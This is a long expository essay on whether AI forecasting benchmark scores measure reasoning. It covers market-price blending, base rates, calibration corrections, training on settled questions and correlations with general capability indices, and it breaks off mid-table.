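Beating a liquid market is hard because the price already reflects the judgment of people with money at stake, some of whom know the subject well. A system that reasoned as well as the traders from the same information would only match the price. Failing to beat the price is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning. A more forgiving test is whether the system's forecast and the price combined are more accurate than the price alone.

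Alur and colleagues compared their AI system's forecasts with market prices on 322 markets in politics, economics and technology. They took each market at five dates, which made 1,610 questions. The market prices had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system's forecasts 0.126. A blend that gave about two-thirds of the weight to the market and one-third to the system scored 0.106, better than either. For example, if the market price were 40% and the system's forecast 70%, the blend would be about 50%.

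It may seem odd that a worse forecaster can improve a better one. The explanation is that averaging cancels some of their separate mistakes. If w is the system's weight, then

Brier score of blend = w × system's score + (1 − w) × market's score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. A system that copies the price has a D of zero, so blending it with the market achieves nothing. Here the weighted average of the two scores is about 0.116, and the blend did better than that by about 0.010. This implies a D of roughly 0.044, or a typical disagreement of about 21 percentage points. The system was plainly not copying these markets, and its disagreements were informative enough to be worth a third of the weight.

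The 95% interval for the system's weight, 0.12 to 0.47, excludes zero. But the five questions from each market share an outcome, so the effective sample size is closer to 322 than to 1,610. All the markets had closed before the test, so the system's searches may have picked up some later information. Blending did not help on the 76 ForecastBench questions, where it scored 0.079, compared with 0.075 for the system alone. The 0.075 matches the score of the version that had already seen the price, which may be why adding the price again did not help.

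Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, applied a similar test to 370,972 ForecastBench forecasts from 25 rounds. It measured how much adding a model's forecast to the market price improved predictions of outcomes. The gain was about 0.001 in the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is like raising that probability from 50% to 50.05%. The gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026, although the models improved greatly in other ways.

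For superforecasters, the same measure was about 0.09, which is like going from 50% to nearly 55%. The human figure comes from one round and 23 people who had answered at least 20 market questions, so its exact size is uncertain. Vaticinus also develops its own forecasting systems.

The two studies can be reconciled because they tested different setups. Alur and colleagues' system ran its own searches, while Vaticinus mainly tested models on ForecastBench's standard prompts, which supplied some news articles at most. Outside systems that did their own research seemed to add somewhat more information to the market price, though Vaticinus calls this evidence fragile. If it holds up, most of what AI adds to market prices comes from research, and larger models alone add little.

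An ordinary leaderboard cannot show whether a system used judgment or copied market prices, even if it subtracts the market's score from every entrant's. When all entrants have answered the same questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and a system that copies skilfully keeps its place.

Models' own forecasts have still improved. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year when they couldn't see the market price, but by only 0.015 when they could, because copying the price hid much of the progress. Some of that progress may be models getting better at working out what traders already know, which would take reasoning even if it provided no information beyond the price.

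### Why parity came first on dataset questions

Dataset questions have no market price to copy, but the past values of each series are usually public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. By mid-July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Dominus dates Cassi's first lead on market questions to 29 June.

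Positions on that leaderboard can change quickly. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March and only one in April. Seventeen entries from several developers are harder to attribute to chance, although entries that use similar methods may get lucky on the same questions.

Much of the machines' advantage comes from the amount of work they can do. Answering all of one round's dataset questions can require 2,000 probabilities. A program can download every series and count how often it rose over a week, a month or a year. In 2024, each superforecaster started with 20 questions and had nine days. Few people would use that time to tabulate how a share price had moved over eight different horizons, and doing so would make poor use of their skill.

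The templates also leave less to reason about, because they specify which series matters, what to compare it with and over what period. Someone forecasting whether a government will fall has to make these choices themselves.

### From a base rate to a forecast

One question from September 2025 was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their average in the 30 days before 27 December. At first sight the probability seems to be about 50%, since the number should be above average about half the time.

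Suppose the past twelve 30-day periods had 24 riots, an average of two per period, but 15 of the riots came in two violent periods and none of the other ten periods had more than two. (These numbers are invented.) The count was above average in two of the twelve periods, so the base rate is 17%. If that is the true probability, a forecast of 17% has an expected Brier score of 0.139, compared with 0.25 for a coin-flip forecast of 50%. The forecaster gets this large improvement by counting past riots, without knowing anything about Philippine politics.

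Now suppose that mass protests against corruption break out a few days before the forecast is due. How far the forecast should move depends on how much more common such protests are before violent periods than before calm ones. If they are five times as common, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five, so odds of 1 to 5 become even and the forecast rises to 50%.

That would be right if the count started at once, but it starts at the end of November, two months after the forecast, and the protests may be over by then. If protests are only twice as common two months before a violent period as before a calm one, the odds become 2 to 5 and the forecast is 29%. No database lists either ratio, so the forecaster has to estimate them from what happened to similar movements, how the government is responding and whether the organisers have planned more marches.

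Alur and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a property example. Recent sales of similar buildings give a reasonable statistical forecast of whether a building will gain value. Suppose a news report then reveals that a nearby building's foundations are shifting. Anyone can see that this is bad for the price, but the information is hard to enter into the statistical model.

### Whether calculating base rates helps

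Surveys of bot developers in Metaculus's tournaments give mixed evidence. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) covers 39 developers from the autumn 2025 season, 29 of whom won prizes. Among the winners, calculating base rates rigorously correlated with a bot's score at 0.38 (p = 0.032). Of the top 15 winners, 40% said their bots did this, compared with 7% of the lower half.

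The result did not repeat in the spring 2026 survey, *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, where the correlation was 0.02 among the 41 bots with an answer to that question. The autumn result may have been luck, since the survey tested many strategies and a few will look useful by chance. The difference between the bots may also have shrunk, because Metaculus's standard prompt already includes a question about what would happen if nothing changed, so even a bot that doesn't explicitly calculate a base rate may use a rough one.

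Bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets did better in spring, with a correlation of 0.34. However, after correction for the number of strategies tested, about a third of findings that strong would be false positives. If the link is real, it supports the suspicion that some bots came close to Metaculus's professionals partly by using another crowd's forecasts.

Comparisons with simple statistical methods are stronger evidence against the idea that dataset questions test general reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, says that classical methods such as ARIMA, which extrapolates a series from its own past values and errors, perform well and need little compute. Language models that work from a prompt alone can be less accurate than these methods on numerical series. The review also finds little evidence that adding a language model improves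 on dedicated time-series models, which are far smaller.

A good score on such questions may therefore require very little reasoning. Entering a simple statistical program in the dataset half of ForecastBench would test this. Its score would be a baseline for dataset questions, as 70.93 is for market questions, and would show how much the leading systems add to extrapolation.

Language models have sometimes struggled to beat simple baselines. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 entered a live forecasting tournament and did not do significantly better than a constant forecast of 50%. Using base rates sensibly is an improvement on that, whatever the skill is called.

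### Choosing what to count

Defenders of the reasoning view can reply that finding a base rate takes judgment. The forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that the new one most resembles, and different classes give different base rates. In the Philippine example, one could count all the 30-day periods of the past year, every December on record, or only the periods that followed mass protests. The last group is the most relevant but probably the smallest, so its frequency is the least reliable. Weighing relevance against sample size is an example of reasoning under uncertainty.

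The behaviour of AI systems gives this reply some support. Alur and colleagues found that separate runs of their system on the same question could disagree widely, sometimes because a run had relied on the wrong base rate. They added a supervising model that identified such disagreements and ran further searches to resolve them. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the Brier score was 0.1125 with the supervisor and 0.1140 with a plain average of the runs. The supervisor also corrected other mistakes, so the choice of base rate accounts for only part of this small improvement. A model that combined the same forecasts without further searches did worse than the plain average.

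The reply is much stronger for market questions than for dataset questions, where the template already fixes most of the choices. But some market questions hardly test the skill either. One ForecastBench question asked whether a disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. A forecaster could count billion-dollar infrastructure failures, major cyberattacks or attacks by AI systems, and every sensible choice gives a probability close to zero.

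On a question about a rare disaster, good judgment might mean knowing whether the chance is 3% or 0.1%. That thirtyfold difference could decide whether a policy is worth selling for an insurer, but if the disaster doesn't happen, the two forecasts differ by only 0.0009 in Brier score.

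## Calibration and the training that improves it

A developer can improve a model's Brier score just by making its probabilities bolder or more cautious. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of reasoning therefore needs to know how much such adjustments improve it in practice.

### Rescaling a forecast

The standard correction is Platt scaling. It takes the log-odds of a forecast, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), multiplies them by one constant and adds another:

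new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A multiplier (a) above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, and one between 0 and 1 pulls them towards it. The shift (b) raises or lowers every forecast. Developers usually choose the values of a and b that would have worked best on questions already settled.

With a multiplier of 2 and no shift, the correction squares the odds. A forecast of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. A forecast of 0.85 has odds of about 5.7, which become about 32, or 0.97. The second forecast is still higher than the first, and any positive multiplier keeps all forecasts in the same order. Resolution therefore stays the same, and only calibration error changes.

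If events forecast at 60% happen 69% of the time, raising the forecast to 69% improves the expected Brier score on those questions by about 0.0085. If they happen 60% of the time, the same change worsens the expected score by the same amount.

Murphy also tried a version with a separate shift for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources. This version can change the ranking because it may raise forecasts from one source and lower those from another. If most questions about swimming records resolve Yes and most prediction market questions resolve No, the shifts supply base rates as well as correcting confidence. Murphy warns that the measured gains may be overstated, because the data used to fit the correction could include forecasts of the same question from other dates.

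### Hedging and overconfidence

Metaculus applied this kind of correction to bots' forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, both statistically significant gains. The gain on yes-or-no questions is nearly as large as the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 over the market on ForecastBench, though the two figures come from different sets of questions.

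Alur and colleagues used a fixed multiplier of √3 (about 1.73) proposed in earlier theoretical work, so they did not have to fit it to the benchmark. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it improved the score of their system's averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters, who scored 0.1110, to slightly ahead of them, although the final difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

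The correction worked because the forecasts were too close to 50%. According to Alur and colleagues, a model may forecast 60% when 85% would be right, or give a near-certain event only 95% to allow for the unexpected. They suspect this hedging comes from the training stage in which people rate a model's answers.

Hedging is hard to identify in a single forecast, because only a pattern over many questions can show that a model is too cautious. In one example that Alur and colleagues count as hedging, OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance that César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It calculated from the record's 14-year survival that he had about a 0.13% chance of losing it in any given week, but settled on a 97% chance that he would keep it, partly to allow for unknowns. But the month included the Paris Olympics, where the fastest swimmers would race that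 distance, so 97% may have been sensible.

People's pooled forecasts can also be too cautious. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored best with a multiplier of 1.72. Pooling may explain some of this. If several people each say 70% based on different evidence, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%, but the median is still 70%. Alur and colleagues' system stayed ahead when they scaled both sets of forecasts, so its lead did not depend on correcting only the system's forecasts.

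This correction does not help every model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same multiplier to GPT-5.1 with web search, and the model's Brier score got 1.7% worse. One possible reason is that this paper scaled single forecasts, while the earlier study scaled averages, which tend to be closer to 50% than the forecasts they combine.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem, overconfidence, in models tested on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. A version of Platt scaling improved Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.129. The corrections did not carry over to a third platform, Kalshi, where the formula fitted for Qwen3-32B worsened its score from 0.238 to 0.251. If a benchmark draws on the same sources every fortnight, a developer can fit a correction to those sources,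 but the gain may disappear on questions from other sources.

The scoring rule also matters, because Metaculus's logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, 38% of the prize-winning developers set a minimum and maximum for their bots' probabilities. Among the winners, bots with these limits tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48).

### Averaging repeated runs

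Developers can also run the same model several times and average the answers. For any question,

average Brier score of the runs = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the runs

The average therefore always does at least as well as a typical run, and the improvement equals the variance. In Alur and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, which implies that a run typically differed from the average by about 6.5 percentage points. For Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecasts, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.152 to 0.142, which implies a typical difference of about 10 points. Taking the median of the runs, or dropping the highest and lowest, worked about as well as a plain average.

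Unlike rescaling, averaging can improve the ranking of questions, because it reduces the random errors that put some of them in the wrong order. Dai and colleagues measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. For Qwen3-32B, averaging the forecasts from ten runs raised this figure from 66% to 70%, while Platt scaling left it at 66%.

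So averaging can add resolution without teaching the model anything new, because the model already had the relevant knowledge but applied it inconsistently. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the forecasts share, which may be why Tao and colleagues gained nothing by averaging the four models in ForecastGym. The average scored 0.219, against 0.217 for the best single model.

### Training on settled questions

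Developers can also train a model to make better forecasts instead of correcting them afterwards. They give it settled questions whose answers it should not know and reward its forecasts according to a proper scoring rule. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. This training requires only the outcomes, not examples of good reasoning.

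In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model called OpenForecaster-8B this way. One language model wrote about 745,000 questions, up to three from each of about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. A second model rejected unclear questions, kept the best from each article and removed wording that gave away the answer, which left 52,183. When the researchers skipped this filtering, training made OpenForecaster-8B worse, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

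Most of the questions are open-ended and ask for a name or a place, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, so training on those would often reward bad reasoning. Chandak and colleagues still added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, because training on open-ended questions alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts.

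The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is correct. The calibration part of the reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is c, the expected value of this part is 2cq − q². As with any proper scoring rule, the model maximizes it by reporting the true chance, q = c, which gives an expected value of c².

That gives a model little incentive to guess on hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11 without changing the best value of q. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. When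 they rewarded only correct answers, the model became badly overconfident.

The training algorithm can also distort calibration. GRPO, the usual method, compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes another forecasting system, explains that this division can change the probabilities a model learns to report. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the attempts cluster around 60%. Under a Brier reward, a Yes raises the forecast in proportion to 0.4, and a No lowers it in proportion to 0.6. Since a Yes comes 60% of the time, the two effects cancel on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them equally strong, so the more frequent Yes outcomes push the forecast towards 100%. Chandak and colleagues left the division out.

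OpenForecaster was tested on 302 questions covering May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets it had not trained on. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size, although some larger models gave the right answer more often.

One of their preliminary experiments allows a rough estimate of how much of such a gain is calibration. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the model's accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its average score on the scale above from −0.009 to 0.086 (higher is better). If the untrained model had assigned a probability of 19.3% to every answer, it would have scored 0.193², or 0.037, so a fixed probability could have produced about half of the improvement. But the trained model also scored higher than the 0.050 that a fixed probability of 22.4% would have given it, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong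 ones.

### Whether the training carries over

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster on three benchmarks that involve no forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), and MMLU-Pro (a broad exam). Calibration improved on all three, which is good evidence that the training taught the model more than how often news events happen.

However, the improvement may only reflect a general drop in confidence. If the model was overconfident about everything, lowering its confidence would improve calibration everywhere, even if it got no better at identifying doubtful answers. A more demanding test would measure whether its confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the other benchmarks.

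The model's probabilities became more coherent overall, but less coherent in one respect. On questions about events up to 2028, the detailed results show overall inconsistency falling by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, though the paper's main text gives 44% and 19%. On the first measure, inconsistency between the probabilities of an event and its opposite rose by 46%. Better reasoning about uncertainty should reduce that inconsistency too. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* adds that nobody has yet tested the model with real money or in a tournament against experts.

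Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a larger model, Future-as-a-label-32B, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions written from news articles, with a reward based on the logarithmic score. Dai and colleagues compared both trained models with the untrained Qwen3 models they came from. The table gives Brier scores for each model's stated forecasts and for the same forecasts after two corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression is more flexible and allows any adjustment that never reverses the order of two forecasts. The last column shows how often the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

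| Model | Stated forecasts | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (untrained) | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 63% |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B (untrained) | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 66% |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 68% |

OpenForecaster's lead over the model it was trained from was 0.028 before any correction, 0.010 after Platt scaling and 0.002 after isotonic regression. For the larger pair, the lead fell from 0.021 to 0.004 after Platt scaling and 0.003 after isotonic regression. On these questions, a simple statistical correction produced most of the improvement that training did. Training also improved the ranking, but averaging ten runs of the untrained models improved it about as much for the smaller model and more for the larger one. The comparison somewhat disadvantages OpenForecaster,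 which was trained mainly on open-ended questions.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a model to search for evidence and also found that better calibration was among the main benefits of training. The average gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The other large gain was that the model submitted forecasts more often.

Training seems to have taught at least one system more than to be less confident. On 126 Polymarket questions, the model in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) became more accurate when it was highly confident, yet its confidence still exceeded 90% on 21% of its forecasts, about as often as before training.

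### The larger gap in resolution

In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues found that the average forecasts of their four models were as well calibrated and as widely spread as the market's, but had only about half the resolution. This suggests that poor calibration is not the main weakness of AI forecasters.

About 46.5% of the questions ended in Yes, so a forecaster who gave every question that probability would have a Brier score of about 0.249. Over all the snapshots, the market scored 0.199 and the average of the models scored 0.224, which improved on that baseline by about 0.050 and 0.025. Because the market and the models were equally well calibrated, the difference between them has to come from resolution, and rescaling the models' probabilities could not close it. To do that, the models needed to find or infer more about which events would happen.

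The average hid Claude Sonnet 5's poor calibration. Events that the model gave a probability near 5% happened 38% of the time, an error that adds about 0.11 to its expected Brier score on those questions. This result comes from ForecastGym's single batch of questions.

Dai and colleagues' larger sample also shows a gap that calibration can't explain. After Platt scaling, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.129, against 0.061 for the human crowd. The model ranked an event that happened above one that didn't 72% of the time, compared with 96% for the crowd. The crowd probably had later news than the model, which would exaggerate the difference, but rescaling can't supply that missing information.

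Calibration can still determine the ranking of systems with similar scores. Platt scaling improved the score of Alur and colleagues' system by 0.0064, nearly twice the system's final lead over the superforecasters.

### Whether calibration is part of reasoning

Someone who says 60% instead of 95% because they noticed that an important fact is missing is reasoning about the limits of their own knowledge. A formula that changes every 95% to 60% may produce the same number, but it can't identify which forecasts lack an important fact. Good calibration on average is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster recognizes what they don't know. Their confidence should also vary appropriately from question to question.

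Models' stated confidence is a poor guide to this ability. Dai and colleagues found that how confident models said they were in their forecasts had little relation to the size of their errors. Disagreement between repeated runs was a better indicator of error size.

A model's internal activity may contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to estimate from a forecasting model's internal activity whether its answer was right. These estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. But the classifiers had learned from outcomes, and almost any classifier trained that way will be reasonably calibrated on similar questions. Better calibration alone therefore does not prove that the internal activity distinguished doubtful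 answers from reliable ones.

Correcting forecasts one at a time can also produce inconsistent probabilities that a careful reasoner would reject. Suppose a model gives the three candidates in an election 50%, 30% and 20%. Doubling the log-odds of each forecast gives 50%, 15.5% and 5.9%, which add up to only about 71%, although one of the candidates must win. In Yuan and colleagues' test, Platt scaling made inconsistencies of this kind 28% larger.

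Yuan and colleagues' own method trains a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and adjust them together. It improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when they gave the model the questions and probabilities without the reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the evidence and arguments in that reasoning.

How to read a leaderboard depends on whether calibration counts as part of reasoning. If it does, the relevant score is the one a model earns with its own stated probabilities, and a developer's correction formula is outside help, like a supplied price. If calibration is a separate correction, the fairest comparison gives every entrant, including the people, the same kind of correction, fitted on other questions. Scores on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard don't show whether a system's calibration comes from the model itself or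 from a formula applied to its forecasts. Publishing scores with and without a standard correction would show how much of each system's lead remains, and would take little work because the correction needs only past forecasts and outcomes.

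## Whether forecasting scores move with other measures of ability

If forecasting accuracy measures general reasoning, models that forecast well should also do well on tests unrelated to forecasting. Researchers have compared forecasting scores with an index of general ability, users' ratings of chatbots, training compute and performance in simulated worlds. Nearly all the correlations are positive. But they would probably be positive even if forecasting and reasoning were separate skills, because developers have been improving models at almost everything.

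### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The usual yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. Few models have taken all the same tests, so averaging their scores would be unfair. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method that makes them comparable. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

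score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of about 145, though ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. Between ECI 140 and 150, a model's expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

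The ECI calculation doesn't use forecasting results, so checking a forecasting benchmark against ECI isn't circular. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, and ForecastBench is not one of them, although Epoch AI displays ForecastBench results on the same website. The calculation also doesn't use release dates or training compute.

ECI, however, measures knowledge as well as reasoning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, sorts ECI's benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Two of the benchmarks, SimpleQA Verified and TriviaQA, mainly test factual recall. A correlation between forecasting scores and ECI can therefore show that forecasting accuracy rises with general ability, but not whether reasoning or knowledge is responsible.

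Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their index scores predicted, and worse on a benchmark that requires interpreting images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern.

### Forecasting in real and simulated worlds

Among 23 models on the ForecastBench leaderboard, forecasting accuracy has a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with ECI. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, report this figure for comparison with their own benchmark. (In all the correlations with ECI below, a positive number means that more capable models forecast better.)

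A correlation of 0.68 is substantial but not exceptional. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, a correlation of about 0.92. Forecasting may therefore be less closely tied to general ability than long software tasks are, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two figures cover different models and use different kinds of correlation.

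ForecastBench-Sim removes several factors that complicate real-world forecasting scores. It uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Software runs a game between computer-controlled civilizations and pauses at turn 60 to produce a report with about 300 lines of tables and events and six maps. Models then forecast how the game will continue, up to turn 270. They can't look up the outcome online, copy a market price or remember what happened, because the game exists nowhere else. Experimenters can also alter a saved game and replay it to score forecasts of an intervention's effects.

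A typical yes-or-no question is whether the Komi civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The matching numeric question is how many cities it will have then. Other questions cover facts already in the report, to check that the model can read it.

The table gives correlations for Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions. The last column compares these Brier scores with the same models' scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions.

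| Turn the question is about | Correlation with ECI (31 models) | Correlation with ForecastBench dataset scores (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (reading check) | 0.55 | – |
| 90 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 120 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 150 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 180 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 210 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 240 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 270 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| All forecasts (turns 90 to 270) | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The correlation of 0.63 between simulated and real forecasts at turn 90 is good evidence that forecasting accuracy measures general reasoning. Models that did well on real share prices and riot counts also tended to do well in an invented world, where news and memorised facts were no help. The shared skill could still be narrow, because many dataset questions can be answered largely by extending a series. The same is true of forecasting the Komi treasury at turn 90 in the simulation, after it grew from 50 gold to 261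 over the first 60 turns.

Scores on the reading check, which involves finding a figure in a report and takes no foresight, correlated more strongly with ECI than forecasting scores did overall. Better models score higher even on tasks that are easy for almost every model, so a positive correlation with ECI is weak evidence of what a task requires.

The models also forecast rather badly. The nine that Lee and colleagues examined most closely averaged a Brier score of 0.205 at turn 90 but 0.287 at turn 210, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Some of the differences between models at the longer horizons may therefore come from how overconfident they were. The benchmark's 4,655 yes-or-no forecasts also come from only 11 games, so one unexpected war can affect many answers.

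Nobody yet knows how well a skilled person would do. In a pilot with ten people, the group's average forecast on numeric questions had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading probability evenly over the options.

### Chat ratings, compute and release dates

When Karger and colleagues introduced ForecastBench in 2024, they found a correlation of −0.68 between models' Brier scores and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlation between Brier scores and the logarithm of training compute was −0.67. Both correlations are negative because lower Brier scores are better.

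Arena ratings predicted forecasting accuracy about as well as ECI later did. Because Arena ratings reflect how much people like a model's answers, including their style, this result makes it harder to treat the correlation with ECI as a sign of reasoning.

The second result rests on only about nine models, judging by its p-value of 0.046. Karger and colleagues extended the trend line and estimated that models would match superforecasters at 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The upper end of the 95% interval was almost 900 times the lower end.

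Trends by release date have been more useful for prediction. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected parity with superforecasters in late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave a central date of November 2026, with June for dataset questions and August for market questions. AI systems reached parity on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system first led on market questions at the end of June. These results came slightly earlier than projected but well within the margins of error.

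In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten extrapolated a similar trend in Metaculus's scores. Because scaffolds put the best bots about nine months ahead of plain models, it estimated that those bots would score 31 points, compared with 36 for top professionals. It projected that the bots would catch up in about six months. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the professionals' lead was already too small to detect.

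General ability has been rising just as steadily. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A forecaster can extend either trend successfully without knowing which abilities are improving, and the two trends would correlate simply because both are rising.

### How much a correlation of 0.68 can show

The correlation of 0.68 comes from only 23 models, so a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.85. This treats the models as independent, but many are closely related. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that a similar group of 28 models belonged to only 16 release families, and that two of the three Mistral Large entries were the same model under different names. If the 23 models contain as much repetition, they provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval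 widens to roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

Noise has the opposite effect, because random error in either score lowers the measured correlation. If, for example, real differences between models accounted for 70% of the variation in forecasting scores and 95% of the variation in ECI, the correlation between the underlying abilities would be 0.68/√(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.83. The true correlation may well be higher than the published 0.68.

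Release date is a more serious problem. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. To see whether two scores are related apart from a third factor, statisticians calculate a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r<sub>FE</sub> − r<sub>FD</sub> × r<sub>ED</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>FD</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>ED</sub>²))

Here F is forecasting accuracy, E is ECI, D is release date, and each r is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript.

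The reported correlation between forecasting and ECI is 0.68. Suppose that each also has a correlation of 0.8 with release date. The partial correlation, controlling for release date, would then be (0.68 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.11, and knowing a model's ECI would add almost nothing to knowing its release date when predicting its forecasting score. If the correlations with release date were 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.37. Lee and colleagues don't report the correlations with release date, so the real figure is unknown.

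Controlling for release date can also remove too much. If newer models forecast better because developers taught them to reason better, the adjustment removes the effect of better reasoning. A low partial correlation would therefore mean only that the evidence can't separate reasoning from other kinds of progress, not that reasoning doesn't matter.

A better test would compare models released on the same day. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano together, and their ECI scores are 150, 146 and 141. If the more capable model usually forecasts better within such sets, the passage of time can't be the reason. Three models are too few to settle the question, but several developers release models in sets, and researchers could pool the comparisons. The larger models probably know more as well as reason better, so these comparisons wouldn't show how much each contributes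 to their forecasts.

### Looking for discriminant evidence

One way to test whether forecasting goes with reasoning in particular is to compare models' scores with what their general ability, as measured by ECI, predicts. If reasoning makes forecasts accurate, a model that forecasts better than predicted should also tend to do better than predicted on mathematics and logic puzzles, whereas if knowledge makes them accurate, the model should do better than predicted on SimpleQA.

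Ho and colleagues already use such departures to identify models that specialise in coding, and Epoch AI publishes both the forecasting results and the other benchmark scores. There may still be too little data for the test to work. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order, so working out how each relates to forecasting would require precise scores from many models.

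None of the forecasting benchmarks discussed so far has published this comparison. The closest attempt may be *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which also uses Freeciv, but with 475 worlds and a modified version of the game. Models forecast the future, infer hidden facts about each world and predict what would happen if someone changed that world. A composite score combines their results on all three tasks.

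Li and colleagues found that this composite correlated at between 0.79 and 0.95 with four real forecasting leaderboards, and at 0.76 with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They concluded that their benchmark tracks an ability specific to forecasting. If so, this would be the kind of discriminant evidence that is missing.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the correlations come from different sets of models. The general index comparison used 11 models and the leaderboard comparisons used four to six. An appendix gives a fairer comparison, in which the composite and the general index each predict the same models' forecasting scores:

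| Forecasting leaderboard | Models | Correlation with CivWorldBench | Correlation with the general index |
|---|---|---|---|
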